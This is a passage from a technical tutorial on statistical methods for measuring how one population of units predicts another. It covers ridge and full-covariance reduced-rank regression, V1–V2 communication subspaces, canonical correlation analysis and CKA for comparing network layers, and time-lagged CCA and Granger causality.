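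$$\hat{W}_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y,$$

takes the top $r$ eigenvectors of $Y^\top X \hat{W}_\lambda$ as $V_r$, and uses $\hat{W}_\lambda V_r V_r^\top$ as the fitted map.

The choice of matrix in the middle step matters when there is a penalty, because $Y^\top X \hat{W}_\lambda$ and $\hat{Y}^\top\hat{Y}$ are then no longer equal. The main text of Wu and Pillow's tutorial uses $\hat{Y}^\top\hat{Y}$, computed from the ridge predictions, while their appendix derives $Y^\top X \hat{W}_\lambda$, the version above. Only the appendix's version minimises the penalised error exactly, but the two are close when the penalty is small compared with the variation in the source. Paris and Finn also take their directions from the ridge predictions, but they then fit a new ridge regression on the source activity within those directions, so the original coefficients matter less.

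The penalty shrinks weights most in the directions where the source varies least. Along a principal direction of the source with variance $s^2$, ridge multiplies the least-squares weights by $s^2/(s^2 + \lambda/T)$. If $\lambda/T = 1$, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its weight, one with variance 1 keeps half, and one with variance 0.01 keeps about 1%. This is sensible protection against noise, but the fitted map will largely ignore a low-variance direction even if the later layer relies heavily on it. Ridge also handles source units that duplicate each other. In the small network with $s_1 = s_2$, ordinary least squares has no unique solution, but ridge splits the weight equally between the two units. This split is stable, but it doesn't reflect the wiring any better than other splits do.

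Wu and Pillow tested ridge RRR on simulated data with a known map of rank 2 between 50 source and 50 target units. They drew the entries of $U$, $V$ and the source activity from a standard normal distribution and gave each target unit noise with a variance of 2,500. The signal in a typical target unit had a variance of around 100, so even the true map would explain only about 4% of the target's variance. In 50 repetitions at each sample size, ridge RRR recovered the true weights with much less error than ordinary RRR when there were few samples. All the source directions had equal variance in this simulation, so ridge helped even without low-variance directions to suppress.

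They then reanalysed one of Semedo and colleagues' recordings, predicting 37 V2 neurons from 111 V1 neurons, for which a full map has 4,107 weights. They tried ranks from 1 to 10 and penalties from 0 to 10,000, and scored each fit on held-out data. Ridge RRR predicted better than ordinary RRR at every rank. In the version of the tutorial published in November 2026, ordinary RRR predicts best at rank 4 and ridge RRR at rank 7. Wu and Pillow interpret the extra dimensions as real communication that noise would otherwise have hidden. They chose the penalty (5,000) using the same held-out error that they report, which gives ridge a slight advantage, although probably not enough to explain an improvement at every rank. More importantly, the estimated number of dimensions in which the two areas interact nearly doubled when only the fitting method changed.

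### When the errors are uneven or correlated

Minimising total squared error treats an error of a given size as equally serious in every target unit. That is the best choice, in the sense of maximum likelihood, if the noise is normally distributed, independent between units and equal in variance. Full-covariance RRR drops the last two assumptions. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise, it minimises

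$$\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[(Y - XUV^\top)\,\Sigma^{-1}(Y - XUV^\top)^\top\right],$$

which gives less weight to errors in noisy directions. To solve this, one can multiply the target by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which makes the noise equal and uncorrelated, then fit ordinary RRR and multiply the resulting map by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ to return to the original units.

In the two-channel example, this reverses the answer. Dividing the predicted variances of 4 and 9 by the noise variances of 1 and 9 gives 4 and 1, so full-covariance RRR keeps channel 1, with an $R^2$ of only $4/23$. Both answers are valid because channel 2 accounts for more of the target's activity, while channel 1 is the more reliable connection. A report of "the predictive dimension" is therefore incomplete unless it states the error measure.

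In practice the noise covariance $\Sigma$ is unknown, so Wu and Pillow first fit the map assuming equal, independent noise. They then estimate $\Sigma$ from the errors and refit, repeating until the result settles, typically within ten rounds. In simulations with 1,000 samples, the advantage over ordinary RRR grew as they made the noise more uneven by increasing it along one target dimension. On the V1–V2 recording, the full-covariance fit was better than ordinary RRR at every rank above 3, but the gain was smaller than that from ridge. They suggest that the recording was too short to estimate the covariance well. A covariance matrix for 37 neurons has 703 distinct entries, while one for a layer of 768 units has 295,296, so the problem would be worse in most artificial networks.

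Artificial networks are usually deterministic, so the "noise" here is the error of the linear map between layers. It comes from nonlinearity that the map can't fit, from inputs that bypass the source, and from dimensions that the rank limit excludes. These errors may depend on the source activity, which full-covariance RRR does not model. If the target is an exact linear function of the source, the errors can vanish in some directions, and then $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Ordinary or ridge RRR is a simpler first choice, and it is still a valid least-squares approximation whatever the distribution of the errors.

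### Choosing the rank

On the training data, a higher rank never makes the fit worse, so the analyst can't use training error to choose the rank. The standard method is cross-validation. The analyst divides the data into, say, ten folds, fits the map on nine, scores it on the tenth and repeats until each fold has served once as the test set. Doing this for every rank produces a curve of test score against rank that usually rises, peaks and then declines slowly as the extra dimensions fit noise. The folds should consist of whole documents or trials, for the reasons given earlier. If the analyst also tunes a ridge penalty, a further split inside each training set prevents the tuning from inflating the final score.

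Semedo and colleagues chose the smallest rank whose average score was within one standard error of the best, where the standard error measures the uncertainty in the average over folds. Taking the rank at the peak is simpler, but the curve is often nearly flat there, and a different division into folds can move the peak by several ranks. For example, suppose the average $R^2$ for ranks 1 to 5 is 0.100, 0.130, 0.145, 0.150 and 0.148, with a standard error of 0.008 at the peak. The best score is at rank 4, but rank 3 is the smallest rank with a score above 0.142, so the rule selects rank 3.

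This rule gives steadier results and excludes dimensions that add very little. It is deliberately biased towards low ranks, and more so when the data are noisy, because a larger standard error allows lower ranks to qualify. This is fine for a compact description. It is less suitable for deciding whether a connection is truly low-dimensional, because a noisy recording of a high-dimensional connection can also yield a low rank.

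Paris and Finn used a stricter criterion. They tracked the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of predictive performance across the brain recording sites as the rank increased. They chose the first rank at which every percentile curve had reached 99% of its maximum, ignoring any curve that never rose above 0.005. This criterion requires performance to level off on the harder targets too, whereas an average can level off once the map predicts the easiest ones well. It suits questions about a whole layer, where a dimension that matters to only a few units might still be interesting.

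Any such number conceals how evenly the dimensions contribute. Wu and Pillow recommend also reporting the participation ratio, which they calculate from the variances $\lambda_i$ of the predictions along their principal directions:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

The participation ratio equals $r$ when all $r$ dimensions carry the same predicted variance and approaches 1 when a single dimension dominates. For the full map in the two-channel example, it is $13^2/(4^2 + 9^2)$, or about 1.7. A rank-10 map with 95% of its predicted variance shared evenly between two dimensions would have a participation ratio of just over 2, which describes it better than "ten-dimensional" does. Cross-validation is still needed because overfitted dimensions also add to the predicted variance.

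### The evidence that V1 and V2 interact through few dimensions

Semedo and colleagues wanted to know whether V2 follows all of the fluctuations in V1 activity or only some of them. *Inter-area communication in the brain* (Semedo, 2018), a thesis that contains a manuscript of the study, describes the experiment in detail. The team recorded from both areas simultaneously while anaesthetised macaques viewed gratings at eight orientations. Five recording sessions gave 40 data sets, one per orientation and session, each with 400 trials. With ten time intervals per trial, each data set had 4,000 rows of trial-to-trial fluctuations.

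A rank of two between V1 and V2 might be typical of any two groups of neurons recorded this way, so the team held out some of the V1 neurons as a second target for comparison. They matched this group to the V2 neurons in number and firing rates, which left 15 to 31 neurons in each target, and used the remaining V1 neurons as the source for both. They repeated the random selection 25 times and averaged the results.

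| Average over the 40 data sets | Target: V2 neurons | Target: held-out V1 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Variance predicted by one source neuron | 1.35% | 1.11% |
| Variance predicted by all source neurons | 15.2% | 12.9% |
| Predictive dimensions needed | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Dimensions of the target's own shared activity | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The two targets are about equally predictable, but predicting V2 takes fewer dimensions, even though V2 activity was the more complex of the two. The last row shows this complexity, measured by factor analysis, which counts the patterns of activity that neurons share. Predicting the held-out V1 neurons took about as many dimensions as their own activity had, while predicting V2 took fewer than half as many as V2 activity had. Semedo and colleagues called the small set of V1 directions that predict V2 a "communication subspace". These were not the directions in which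 V1 activity varied most, so principal components regression would have been a poor way to find them.

Semedo tested several other explanations. If a few easily predicted V2 neurons each accounted for one dimension, removing them should have lowered the rank, but removing the three best-predicted neurons left the average at 2.2. The V2 neurons also responded to slightly different parts of the visual field from the V1 source neurons, whereas the held-out V1 neurons were better aligned. In sessions where the alignment was equally good, the rank was still lower for V2 (2.6) than for V1 (4.0). The result also held when the length of the time intervals was changed. The 40 data sets aren't fully independent, because eight come from each session, so Semedo repeated the tests on the five session averages. The difference in dimensions remained significant, but the difference between 15.2% and 12.9%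 did not.

Variation in spike counts and incomplete sampling can keep the share of variance predicted low even when the connection is linear. Semedo generated artificial V2 activity that was an exact linear function of the recorded V1 activity, apart from random variation in the spike counts. The score for the real V2 activity was about 70% of the score for this artificial activity. In another simulation, the target was a noiseless linear function of the source, but the analysis used only 100 of the source neurons. The $R^2$ was 0.28 when the source had 500 neurons and 0.10 when it had 10,000. A score of 15% is therefore compatible with a strong linear connection that the electrodes sampled only in part. When every unit of an artificial layer is recorded, incomplete sampling can't explain a low score, which instead suggests nonlinearity or inputs from elsewhere.

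The figure of 2.2 dimensions is harder to defend as an absolute number. With only 100 trials, Semedo found an average of one predictive dimension for each target. Both numbers and the gap between them grew as he added trials, and he expected more data to widen the gap further. Wu and Pillow's best rank of 7 for one recording also suggests that the number may be higher, although they took the peak of the curve and not the smallest rank within one standard error. They analysed only the map to V2, so their result doesn't show whether ridge would raise the V1 number by as much. The evidence supports the claim that V2 follows fewer dimensions of V1 activity than other V1 neurons do, but the number of dimensions remains uncertain.

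These ranks also apply to one orientation at a time, and a map fitted to several orientations together can need a higher rank, as the previous section explained. Semedo used the subspace from one orientation to predict responses to a grating at right angles to it, refitting only the weights within that subspace. The prediction was still about 75% as good as with the second orientation's own subspace, so the two subspaces overlap considerably but are not identical. The same check is easy to run on two layers of an artificial network, using image classes or text genres in place of orientations.

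Finally, the regression used V1 and V2 activity from the same time intervals, so it provides no evidence that the fluctuations travelled from V1 to V2. The case for that direction is anatomical. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model*, which analyses a V1–V2 recording with the same neuron counts, reports that about 95% of V2's incoming connections come from the upper layers of V1. This makes V1 a reasonable choice of source, but it does not rule out common input or signals returning from V2. In a separate analysis of timing, Semedo found that V1 tended to lead early in the response to a grating and V2 later on. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* fits the same kind of ridge RRR but calls the result "additive interaction subspaces", a more accurate name than "communication subspace".

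## Finding correlated directions with canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds pairs of directions, one in each layer, whose activity is most strongly correlated, however large or small that activity is. Reduced-rank regression, by contrast, favours target units with large variance, so rescaling the target can change which directions it keeps. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) traces CCA to Harold Hotelling, who introduced it in 1936. One of his examples was the relation between schoolchildren's reading and arithmetic scores.

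### The algorithm

Let $\Sigma_{xx}$ and $\Sigma_{yy}$ be the covariance matrices of the source and the target. Their cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{xy}$ contains the covariance of each source unit with each target unit. CCA then takes four steps:

1. Whiten each layer by computing $\tilde{x} = \Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}x$ and $\tilde{y} = \Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2}y$. Each whitened layer has variance 1 in every direction, and its units are uncorrelated with one another.
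2. Form the cross-covariance matrix of the whitened layers, $M = \Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{xy}\,\Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2}$.
3. Take its singular value decomposition, $M = APB^\top$. The singular values $\rho_1 \geq \rho_2 \geq \dots$ on the diagonal of $P$ are the canonical correlations.
4. Undo the whitening. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the $i$th columns of $A$ and $B$, the $i$th pair of directions is $u_i = \Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}a_i$ in the source and $v_i = \Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2}b_i$ in the target.

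This works because covariance equals correlation when every direction has variance 1, and the singular value decomposition finds the directions with the greatest covariance. There are as many pairs as the narrower layer has units. The signals $u_i^\top x$ and $v_i^\top y$ have correlation $\rho_i$ with each other and zero correlation with the signals of any other pair.

In the two-channel example from the previous section, the source variances are 1 and 9, the target variances are 5 and 18, and the covariances within the channels are 2 and 9. Everything else is zero, so

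$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \dfrac{2}{\sqrt{1 \times 5}} & 0 \\ 0 & \dfrac{9}{\sqrt{9 \times 18}} \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.894 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.707 \end{pmatrix}.$$

CCA ranks channel 1 first, while RRR on the same data ranks channel 2 first.

The canonical correlations stay the same when either layer's activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix, so units can be rescaled or mixed without affecting the result as long as no information is lost. This is convenient when the units of a layer have no natural scale, but it also causes much of the trouble described below.

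### Regression onto a whitened target

Wu and Pillow point out that CCA and RRR give equivalent solutions when the target is white. To see why, regress the whitened target $\tilde{y}$ on the source. The covariance matrix of the least-squares predictions is

$$\Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{xy}^\top\,\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{xy}\,\Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2} = M^\top M .$$

RRR keeps the top eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the columns of $B$. Their eigenvalues are the squared canonical correlations, so each $\rho_i^2$ is the share of variance that the source predicts along one direction of the whitened target. This share is 0.8 for channel 1 and 0.5 for channel 2. The factor $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}$ also appears in ordinary RRR, so RRR already whitens the predictors and CCA whitens the target as well, as *Two-Manifold Problems* (2011) explains.

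Full-covariance RRR, which gives less weight to errors in noisy directions, keeps the same directions as CCA if we take the noise covariance from the errors of the full least-squares map. Its scores for the two channels, 4 and 1, equal $\rho^2/(1-\rho^2)$, which rises with $\rho$, so both methods rank the directions in the same order.

RRR's ranking is better for measuring how much of the target's activity the source accounts for. Wu and Pillow warn that a pair of CCA directions can be highly correlated but explain very little of the target's variance. For example, if we shrink $y_1$ by a factor of 100, its channel keeps its correlation of 0.894 but predicts a variance of only 0.0004, out of a total target variance of about 18.

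CCA is the better choice when a weak signal might matter. Karakasis and Saad give the example of two mobile-phone base stations that both receive a faint signal from a user on the boundary between their areas. Each station also receives much stronger signals from users close to it. Ranking by variance would discard the faint signal, but CCA can find it because both stations receive it. Weak signals can matter in a neural network too, because a later layer's weights can amplify them.

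Information theory provides another argument. If the activity is normally distributed, each pair of directions contributes $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho_i^2)$ bits to the mutual information between the layers. Channel 1 contributes 1.16 bits and channel 2 only 0.5, although channel 2 accounts for more than twice as much of the target's variance. The formula is less useful in a deterministic network. If any direction of the target is an exact linear function of the source, its correlation is 1 and the formula gives infinity.

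### No direction of its own

Exchanging the source and the target transposes $M$, which leaves its singular values unchanged and swaps the two sets of directions. CCA therefore gives the same result whichever layer comes first. RRR scores can change when the layers are exchanged, but the difference doesn't reveal which way information flows, so CCA's symmetry is not a disadvantage.

The standard probabilistic model behind CCA assumes that a few hidden signals drive both sets of variables and that each set has its own independent noise. It has no arrow from one layer to the other either. Karakasis and Saad describe a result by Francis Bach and Michael Jordan that the model's maximum-likelihood estimates come directly from the canonical directions and correlations. The model extends the earlier example, where a third signal drives both $x$ and $y$, to many dimensions. A high canonical correlation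 therefore fits a common cause at least as naturally as it fits transmission between the layers.

CCA does not identify the direction of information flow. In a feedforward network, the architecture determines it. For brain areas, Kass and colleagues report that Semedo and colleagues applied time delays between the areas before running CCA. The next section covers this approach.

### Correlations that arise by chance

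CCA searches all directions in both layers for the most correlated pair, so with few samples it will find high correlations even in noise. The activity of one unit over $T$ samples is a vector in $T$-dimensional space. The $m$ source units span a subspace of up to $m$ dimensions, and the $n$ target units span one of up to $n$. The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between these subspaces.

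If $m + n$ is larger than $T$, the two subspaces must share at least $m + n - T$ dimensions (assuming that no unit duplicates others), and in each of these the correlation is exactly 1. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) addresses this situation. Two layers of 768 units recorded on 1,000 tokens will have at least 536 perfect correlations, even if they belong to different networks processing unrelated texts.

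Collecting more samples than $m + n$ removes the perfect correlations but not the problem. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) shows that when the number of samples is comparable to the number of units, the sample correlations of independent data stay well above their true value of zero. For two wide layers with $m$ units each and independent, normally distributed activity, the largest sample correlation is about $2\sqrt{c(1-c)}$, where $c = m/T$ is at most one half. For 768 units this gives:

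| Samples | Samples per unit in each layer | Largest correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3,840 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 7,680 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 76,800 | 100 | 0.20 |

These are independent samples, but tokens from the same document resemble one another, so 76,800 tokens from a few hundred documents can produce chance correlations much larger than 0.20.

The problem is common in published work. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* examines 100 analyses from 31 publications that related brain scans to behaviour. Most used fewer than 10 samples per variable, and the number of samples per variable alone predicted the reported correlation with an $R^2$ of 0.83. Most of the results were compatible with true correlations anywhere from zero to about 0.5.

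*Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* describes an attempt to replicate one such study, which had linked brain connectivity to symptoms of depression. The first two canonical correlations in the new data were 0.99 and 0.98, but they fell to about zero on held-out data. The analysis had only about 1.3 people per variable. Following the original procedure, the researchers had also used the same data to select the 150 connectivity measures, out of roughly 30,000, that correlated best with the symptoms.

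The most direct protection against overfitting is to fit the directions $u_i$ and $v_i$ on training documents and then compute the correlation between $u_i^\top x$ and $v_i^\top y$ on test documents, where overfitted directions lose their correlation. *Improved Interpretability of Brain-Behavior CCA With Domain-Driven Dimension Reduction* also recommends relying on out-of-sample validation when the sample is small.

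A shuffling test shows how large a correlation to expect by chance. The analyst pairs the source activity from each document with the target activity from a different one, reruns the whole analysis and repeats this many times. Shuffling whole documents, with their tokens kept in order, preserves the resemblance between neighbouring tokens, whereas shuffling individual tokens would destroy it. Any selection of units must be repeated in every shuffle. The original depression study did not account for its selection step, so its results looked more significant than they were. Shuffling tests whether the layers are related at all, but doesn't correct the size of the correlation. It is also useless if $m + n$ is well above $T$, because the largest correlation is then 1 in both the real and the shuffled data.

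Reducing each layer to its leading principal components before CCA weakens chance correlations because it leaves fewer dimensions to fit. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018) recommends this step for small data sets. With 7,680 samples, going from 768 units to 50 components lowers the largest chance correlation from 0.60 to about 0.16. However, principal components are chosen for variance rather than correlation, so this step can discard strongly correlated directions. If we keep one component per layer in the two-channel example, we keep $x_2$ and $y_2$ and lose the stronger correlation of 0.894.

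Regularisation is a gentler version of the same idea. As in ridge regression, one adds a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix before inverting it, here to limit how much whitening can magnify directions with little variance. But this changes what the method looks for. Adding 1 to all four variances in the example turns the singular values into

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{2 \times 6}} \approx 0.58 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{9}{\sqrt{10 \times 19}} \approx 0.65,$$

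so channel 2 now comes first. As the constant grows, the method ranks directions more and more by covariance instead of correlation. Held-out data can help to choose the constant, but a regularised ranking is a compromise between the two criteria, and anyone reporting it should give the constant.

### From CCA to centered kernel alignment

CCA entered machine learning through nonlinear versions, the first of which appeared in 2000, according to Karakasis and Saad. Researchers later began using CCA to compare networks, for example to find out whether two networks trained from different starting points develop similar layers. For this they needed one number per pair of layers instead of a list of correlations. Pasad's (2025) thesis on speech models, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, describes the main proposals for reducing the list to one number.

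Maithra Raghu and colleagues introduced singular vector CCA (SVCCA) in 2017, based on the idea that directions with little variance are mostly noise. SVCCA applies a singular value decomposition to each layer and keeps enough of the highest-variance directions to account for a set share of the variance, typically 99%. It then runs CCA on those directions and averages the correlations. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues proposed projection-weighted CCA, which replaces the plain average with one that gives more weight to correlations between signals that make up more of a layer's activity. If $x_j$ is the activity of unit $j$ in one of the two layers over all samples, and $h_i$ is the $i$th canonical signal in that layer, scaled to length 1, the weight of $\rho_i$ is proportional to $\sum_j |\langle x_j, h_i\rangle|$.

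In 2019, Simon Kornblith and colleagues criticised the property that CCA results don't change under any invertible matrix. Once a layer has at least as many units as there are samples, its units will generally span the whole sample space, and so will those of any other layer that wide. A measure with this property then has no means of telling such layers apart. The team proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead, whose linear version is

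$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ignores rotations and uniform rescaling of a layer but not arbitrary mixing. Pasad notes that statisticians had already introduced the same quantity as the RV coefficient.

The measures disagree even about the two-channel example, where nothing is uncertain:

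| Measure | How it combines the channels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average CCA | equally | 0.80 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | equally, since both channels survive the cut | 0.80 |
| Projection-weighted CCA, weights from the source | 1 to 3 | 0.75 |
| Linear CKA | by squared covariance, 4 to 81 | 0.50 |

CKA is lower because it depends on how variance is distributed within each layer as well as on how the layers are related. None of the four scores measures what fraction of any quantity passes from source to target.

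Small samples also inflate CKA. If two unrelated layers each have $m$ units of independent noise with equal variance, their CKA over $T$ samples is about $m/(T+m)$, which is 0.43 for 768 units and 1,000 samples. The inflation is smaller in layers whose variance lies in a few directions, but CKA needs a shuffled baseline as much as CCA does.

### Similarity across the layers of speech models

Pasad used projection-weighted CCA to track how activations change through the layers of several speech models. These models first turn each short frame of audio into a vector, which Pasad calls layer 0, and then pass these vectors through 12 or 24 transformer layers. Pasad compared each transformer layer with layer 0 on about 180,000 frames from 500 recordings, using 80% of the data to fit the directions, 10% to tune the regularisation and 10% to score the result.

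The pattern depended on the training objective. In wav2vec 2.0, which is trained to recover the layer-0 features of masked stretches of audio, similarity to layer 0 was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. In Whisper, which is trained to produce text, similarity fell steadily with depth. In an untrained network, the activations changed little from layer to layer.

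These curves do not measure information flow, and low similarity is poor evidence that a layer has lost information. The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 receive their input only through the middle ones, so everything they share with layer 0 must have passed through the layers where similarity was lowest. The middle layers presumably held that information in a nonlinear form or in the vectors of neighbouring frames, and a frame-by-frame linear comparison would miss it in either case.

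High similarity is weak evidence of transmission for other reasons. Even the untrained network's layers resembled one another, as expected when each layer adds its output to a running sum. If a layer adds to every direction an unrelated signal with a tenth of that direction's variance, all the canonical correlations with the previous state are still about 0.95. Whatever the layer computed is in the added signal, which lowers the correlations. Separate networks that process the same recordings can also score highly on these measures, although no signal passes between them.

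CCA can be more informative when it compares a layer with a known property of the input instead of with another layer. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, compared each layer with labels for the phoneme, the word and the speaker. HuBERT, another speech model, trains in rounds, and in each new round it learns to predict categories derived from the previous round's activations. Huo and Dunbar trained a copy of HuBERT with wav2vec 2.0's objective, which made little difference, but the second round of training raised the peak correlation with word identity from about 0.6 to 0.66 and lowered the correlation with speaker identity in the final layers. A wav2vec 2.0 model with as many training updates as two rounds of HuBERT still resembled the first-round models, so longer training alone doesn't explain the change.

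Unlike a comparison of two layers, such a comparison identifies a message, but it doesn't show that later layers use it. Pasad found that wav2vec 2.0 and a similar model, WavLM, had similar canonical correlations with word identity but differed considerably on a test that fits no map. The test averaged the frames of each spoken word and used the angle between two averages to judge whether the recordings contained the same word. CCA measures what the best linear map can extract from a layer, but the next layer's weights may extract something else.

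## Using time lags to infer direction

Canonical correlation analysis of simultaneous activity gives the same result whichever layer comes first. Measuring one layer slightly earlier than the other breaks this symmetry, because causes come before their effects. If activity in $X$ predicts later activity in $Y$ better than activity in $Y$ predicts later activity in $X$, then $X$ leads $Y$. This is the usual way to infer direction when no architecture fixes the order. It requires a time axis along which influence travels, and it can fail badly when an unrecorded signal reaches both layers.

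### Correlation as a function of delay

Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022), in *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity*, ran CCA on V1 and V2 many times, each time with a different delay between the two areas. Their measure is

$$C(t,d) = \max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}\left(X_t\,a,\; Y_{t+d}\,b\right),$$

where $X_t$ holds V1 activity in a short window starting at time $t$, and $Y_{t+d}$ holds V2 activity in a window starting $d$ later. A positive $d$ means that V1 comes first. They kept only the largest canonical correlation, because the next one was about 60% lower and close to chance. They chose CCA over the reduced-rank regression of their 2019 study because it treats the two areas alike, so one analysis covers positive and negative delays.

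The V1–V2 recordings came from the 2019 study and were made in anaesthetised macaques. Each grating appeared for 1.28 seconds, followed by a blank screen for 1.5 seconds. The team again analysed fluctuations around each neuron's average response, but this time pooled all the grating orientations. For V1 and V2, they used 80-millisecond windows divided into 1-millisecond intervals, which are fine enough to detect very short delays.

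Shortly after the grating appeared, the correlation in an example session peaked at a delay of 3 ms, with V1 leading. During the blank screen, when activity was spontaneous, the peak was broad and centred near −15 ms, with V2 leading. To summarise each curve, the team computed a feedforward ratio,

$$\frac{A_+ - A_-}{A_+ + A_-},$$

where $A_+$ is the area under the curve at positive delays and $A_-$ the area at negative delays. The ratio is zero for a symmetric curve. For V1 and V2 it averaged −0.005 late in the grating's presentation and −0.040 during the blank screen. In awake macaques, the ratio for V1 and V4 (an area further along the visual pathway) fell from 0.088 early in the response to −0.038 late in it. All five sessions showed this fall. The early V1–V4 peak was at about 25 ms, although here the intervals were themselves 25 ms long.

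These asymmetries are small. A ratio of 0.088 means that the area on the V1-first side is about 19% larger than the area on the other side, and a ratio of −0.038 means that it is about 7% smaller. So although the team calls the early period "feedforward-dominated", the term doesn't mean that information flows only one way. The true imbalance could be larger, because chance correlation adds to both areas and moves the ratio towards zero.

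The directions changed along with the timing. The V1 and V2 directions that were most correlated soon after the grating appeared captured only 36% as much correlation in the spontaneous period as directions fitted to that period. Directions from late in the grating's presentation captured 94% as much correlation in the middle of the presentation as directions fitted to the middle. The same neurons took part in both kinds of interaction, so the interactions differed in the neurons' patterns of joint activity.

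### What the controls rule out

V1 responds to a new grating before V2 does, so V1 could appear to lead even if the areas were not connected. Subtracting the average responses removes most of this effect. As a check, the team also paired V1 activity from each trial with V2 activity from a different trial and repeated the analysis 100 times. This pairing preserves the timing of each area's responses but breaks any link between their fluctuations. The early V1-first peak and the later shift towards V2 both disappeared in the mismatched trials.

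The curves could also reflect changes within a single area. To test this, the team split each area's neurons into two random groups and analysed the groups as if they were separate areas. The resulting curves had no early peak and were symmetric later in the trial.

The most informative control relied on an anatomical difference between the two directions. Connections from V1 to V2 mostly join neurons that respond to the same part of the visual field, while connections from V2 to V1 are less precise. In five extra sessions, the team recorded V1 and V2 neurons whose preferred locations were 3.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 0.6 degrees in the original sessions. The fast early peak had an average height of 0.008 in the aligned sessions and 0.0025 in the misaligned ones. Every aligned session had a higher peak than every misaligned one, which gives a $p$-value of 0.008, the lowest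 possible with five sessions of each kind. The later shift towards V2 was still present in the misaligned sessions, which fits the lower precision of the connections from V2 to V1.

A third area that sends the same fluctuations to V1 and then, slightly later, to V2 could pass the shuffling test, because its signal varies from trial to trial. It could also pass the within-area test if it reached all the neurons of an area at once. The misaligned sessions make this explanation less likely for the 3 ms peak, because the third area's input would need to be as spatially precise as the V1–V2 connections. The explanation is also less likely because the recordings came from V1's output layers and V2's input layers. The evidence for feedback is weaker, and Semedo and colleagues accept that the feedback signal may involve longer loops or input to both areas from more distant ones.

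### Predicting a series beyond its own past

Slow signals cause a different problem. Let $y$ be a signal that keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, plus some noise, and let $x_t = y_{t-1}$, so $x$ is a delayed copy of $y$. The correlation between $x$ now and $y$ one step later is 0.81, although $x$ has no effect on $y$, because $y$ resembles its own past and $x$ repeats that past. Comparing the correlations at positive and negative delays gives the right direction here, but checking only the positive delay would be misleading.

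The remedy is Granger causality, the test applied earlier to pairs of neurons in mice, which asks whether the source improves a prediction that already uses the target's past. A vector autoregression predicts each series from the recent past of all the series. With $p$ lags, its equation for the target is

$$y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} A_k\,y_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} B_k\,x_{t-k} + e_t .$$

If $x$ and $y$ are whole layers, $A_k$ and $B_k$ are matrices. The analyst fits the equation by least squares, once with the $x$ terms and once without them. The usual measure of the improvement is

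$$F_{x\to y} = \ln \frac{\sigma^2(y_t \mid \text{past of } y)}{\sigma^2(y_t \mid \text{past of } y \text{ and } x)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the prediction error. For a target with several units, the determinant of the error covariance matrix replaces the variance. In the delayed-copy example, $F_{x\to y}$ is zero because the past of $x$ adds nothing to the past of $y$. $F_{y\to x}$ is infinite, because $y$ predicts $x$ without error. Infinite values can easily occur in deterministic networks, where they show only that the prediction is exact.

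Transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, replaces the error variance with entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

$$T_{x\to y} = H(y_t \mid \text{past of } y) - H(y_t \mid \text{past of } y \text{ and } x).$$

Transfer entropy can detect nonlinear influence. If $x$ is normally distributed white noise (independent from one step to the next) and $y_t = x_{t-1}^2$, a linear autoregression detects no influence of $x$ on $y$, but the transfer entropy from $x$ to $y$ is positive. However, transfer entropy requires estimating whole probability distributions, which is difficult for more than a few units.

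For normally distributed data the two measures are equivalent. A normal variable with variance $\sigma^2$ has entropy $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$. Substituting the two error variances and subtracting gives

$$T_{x\to y} = \tfrac12 \ln \frac{\sigma^2(y_t \mid \text{past of } y)}{\sigma^2(y_t \mid \text{past of } y \text{ and } x)} = \tfrac12\,F_{x\to y}.$$

*Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (Amblard and Michel, 2009) shows that the equivalence also holds when the prediction takes other series into account. The paper includes the factor of one half in its Granger index, so the two measures are equal in its notation.

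They also separate out the dependence between $x$ and $y$ within a single time step, which remains after accounting for both pasts. This part is symmetric, so it provides no evidence of direction. If the time steps are too long, more of the dependence falls into this symmetric part. With 20 ms intervals, for instance, an influence that takes 3 ms mostly falls within one interval, and the analysis can no longer show which area came first.

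These models need many weights when layers are wide. Two layers of 768 units with ten lags give 15,360 predictors for each target unit, or about 11.8 million weights in the target layer's equation. A practical alternative is to subtract what the target's past predicts from both source and target, then fit a low-rank map between the residuals. As with the earlier methods, the analyst should compute the improvement on held-out trials or documents.

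### A driver outside the recording

Granger causality can be strong, and entirely one-sided, between signals that don't influence each other. Let $z$ be normally distributed white noise with variance 1. Two other signals copy it after different delays:

$$x_t = z_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = z_{t-2} + n_t ,$$

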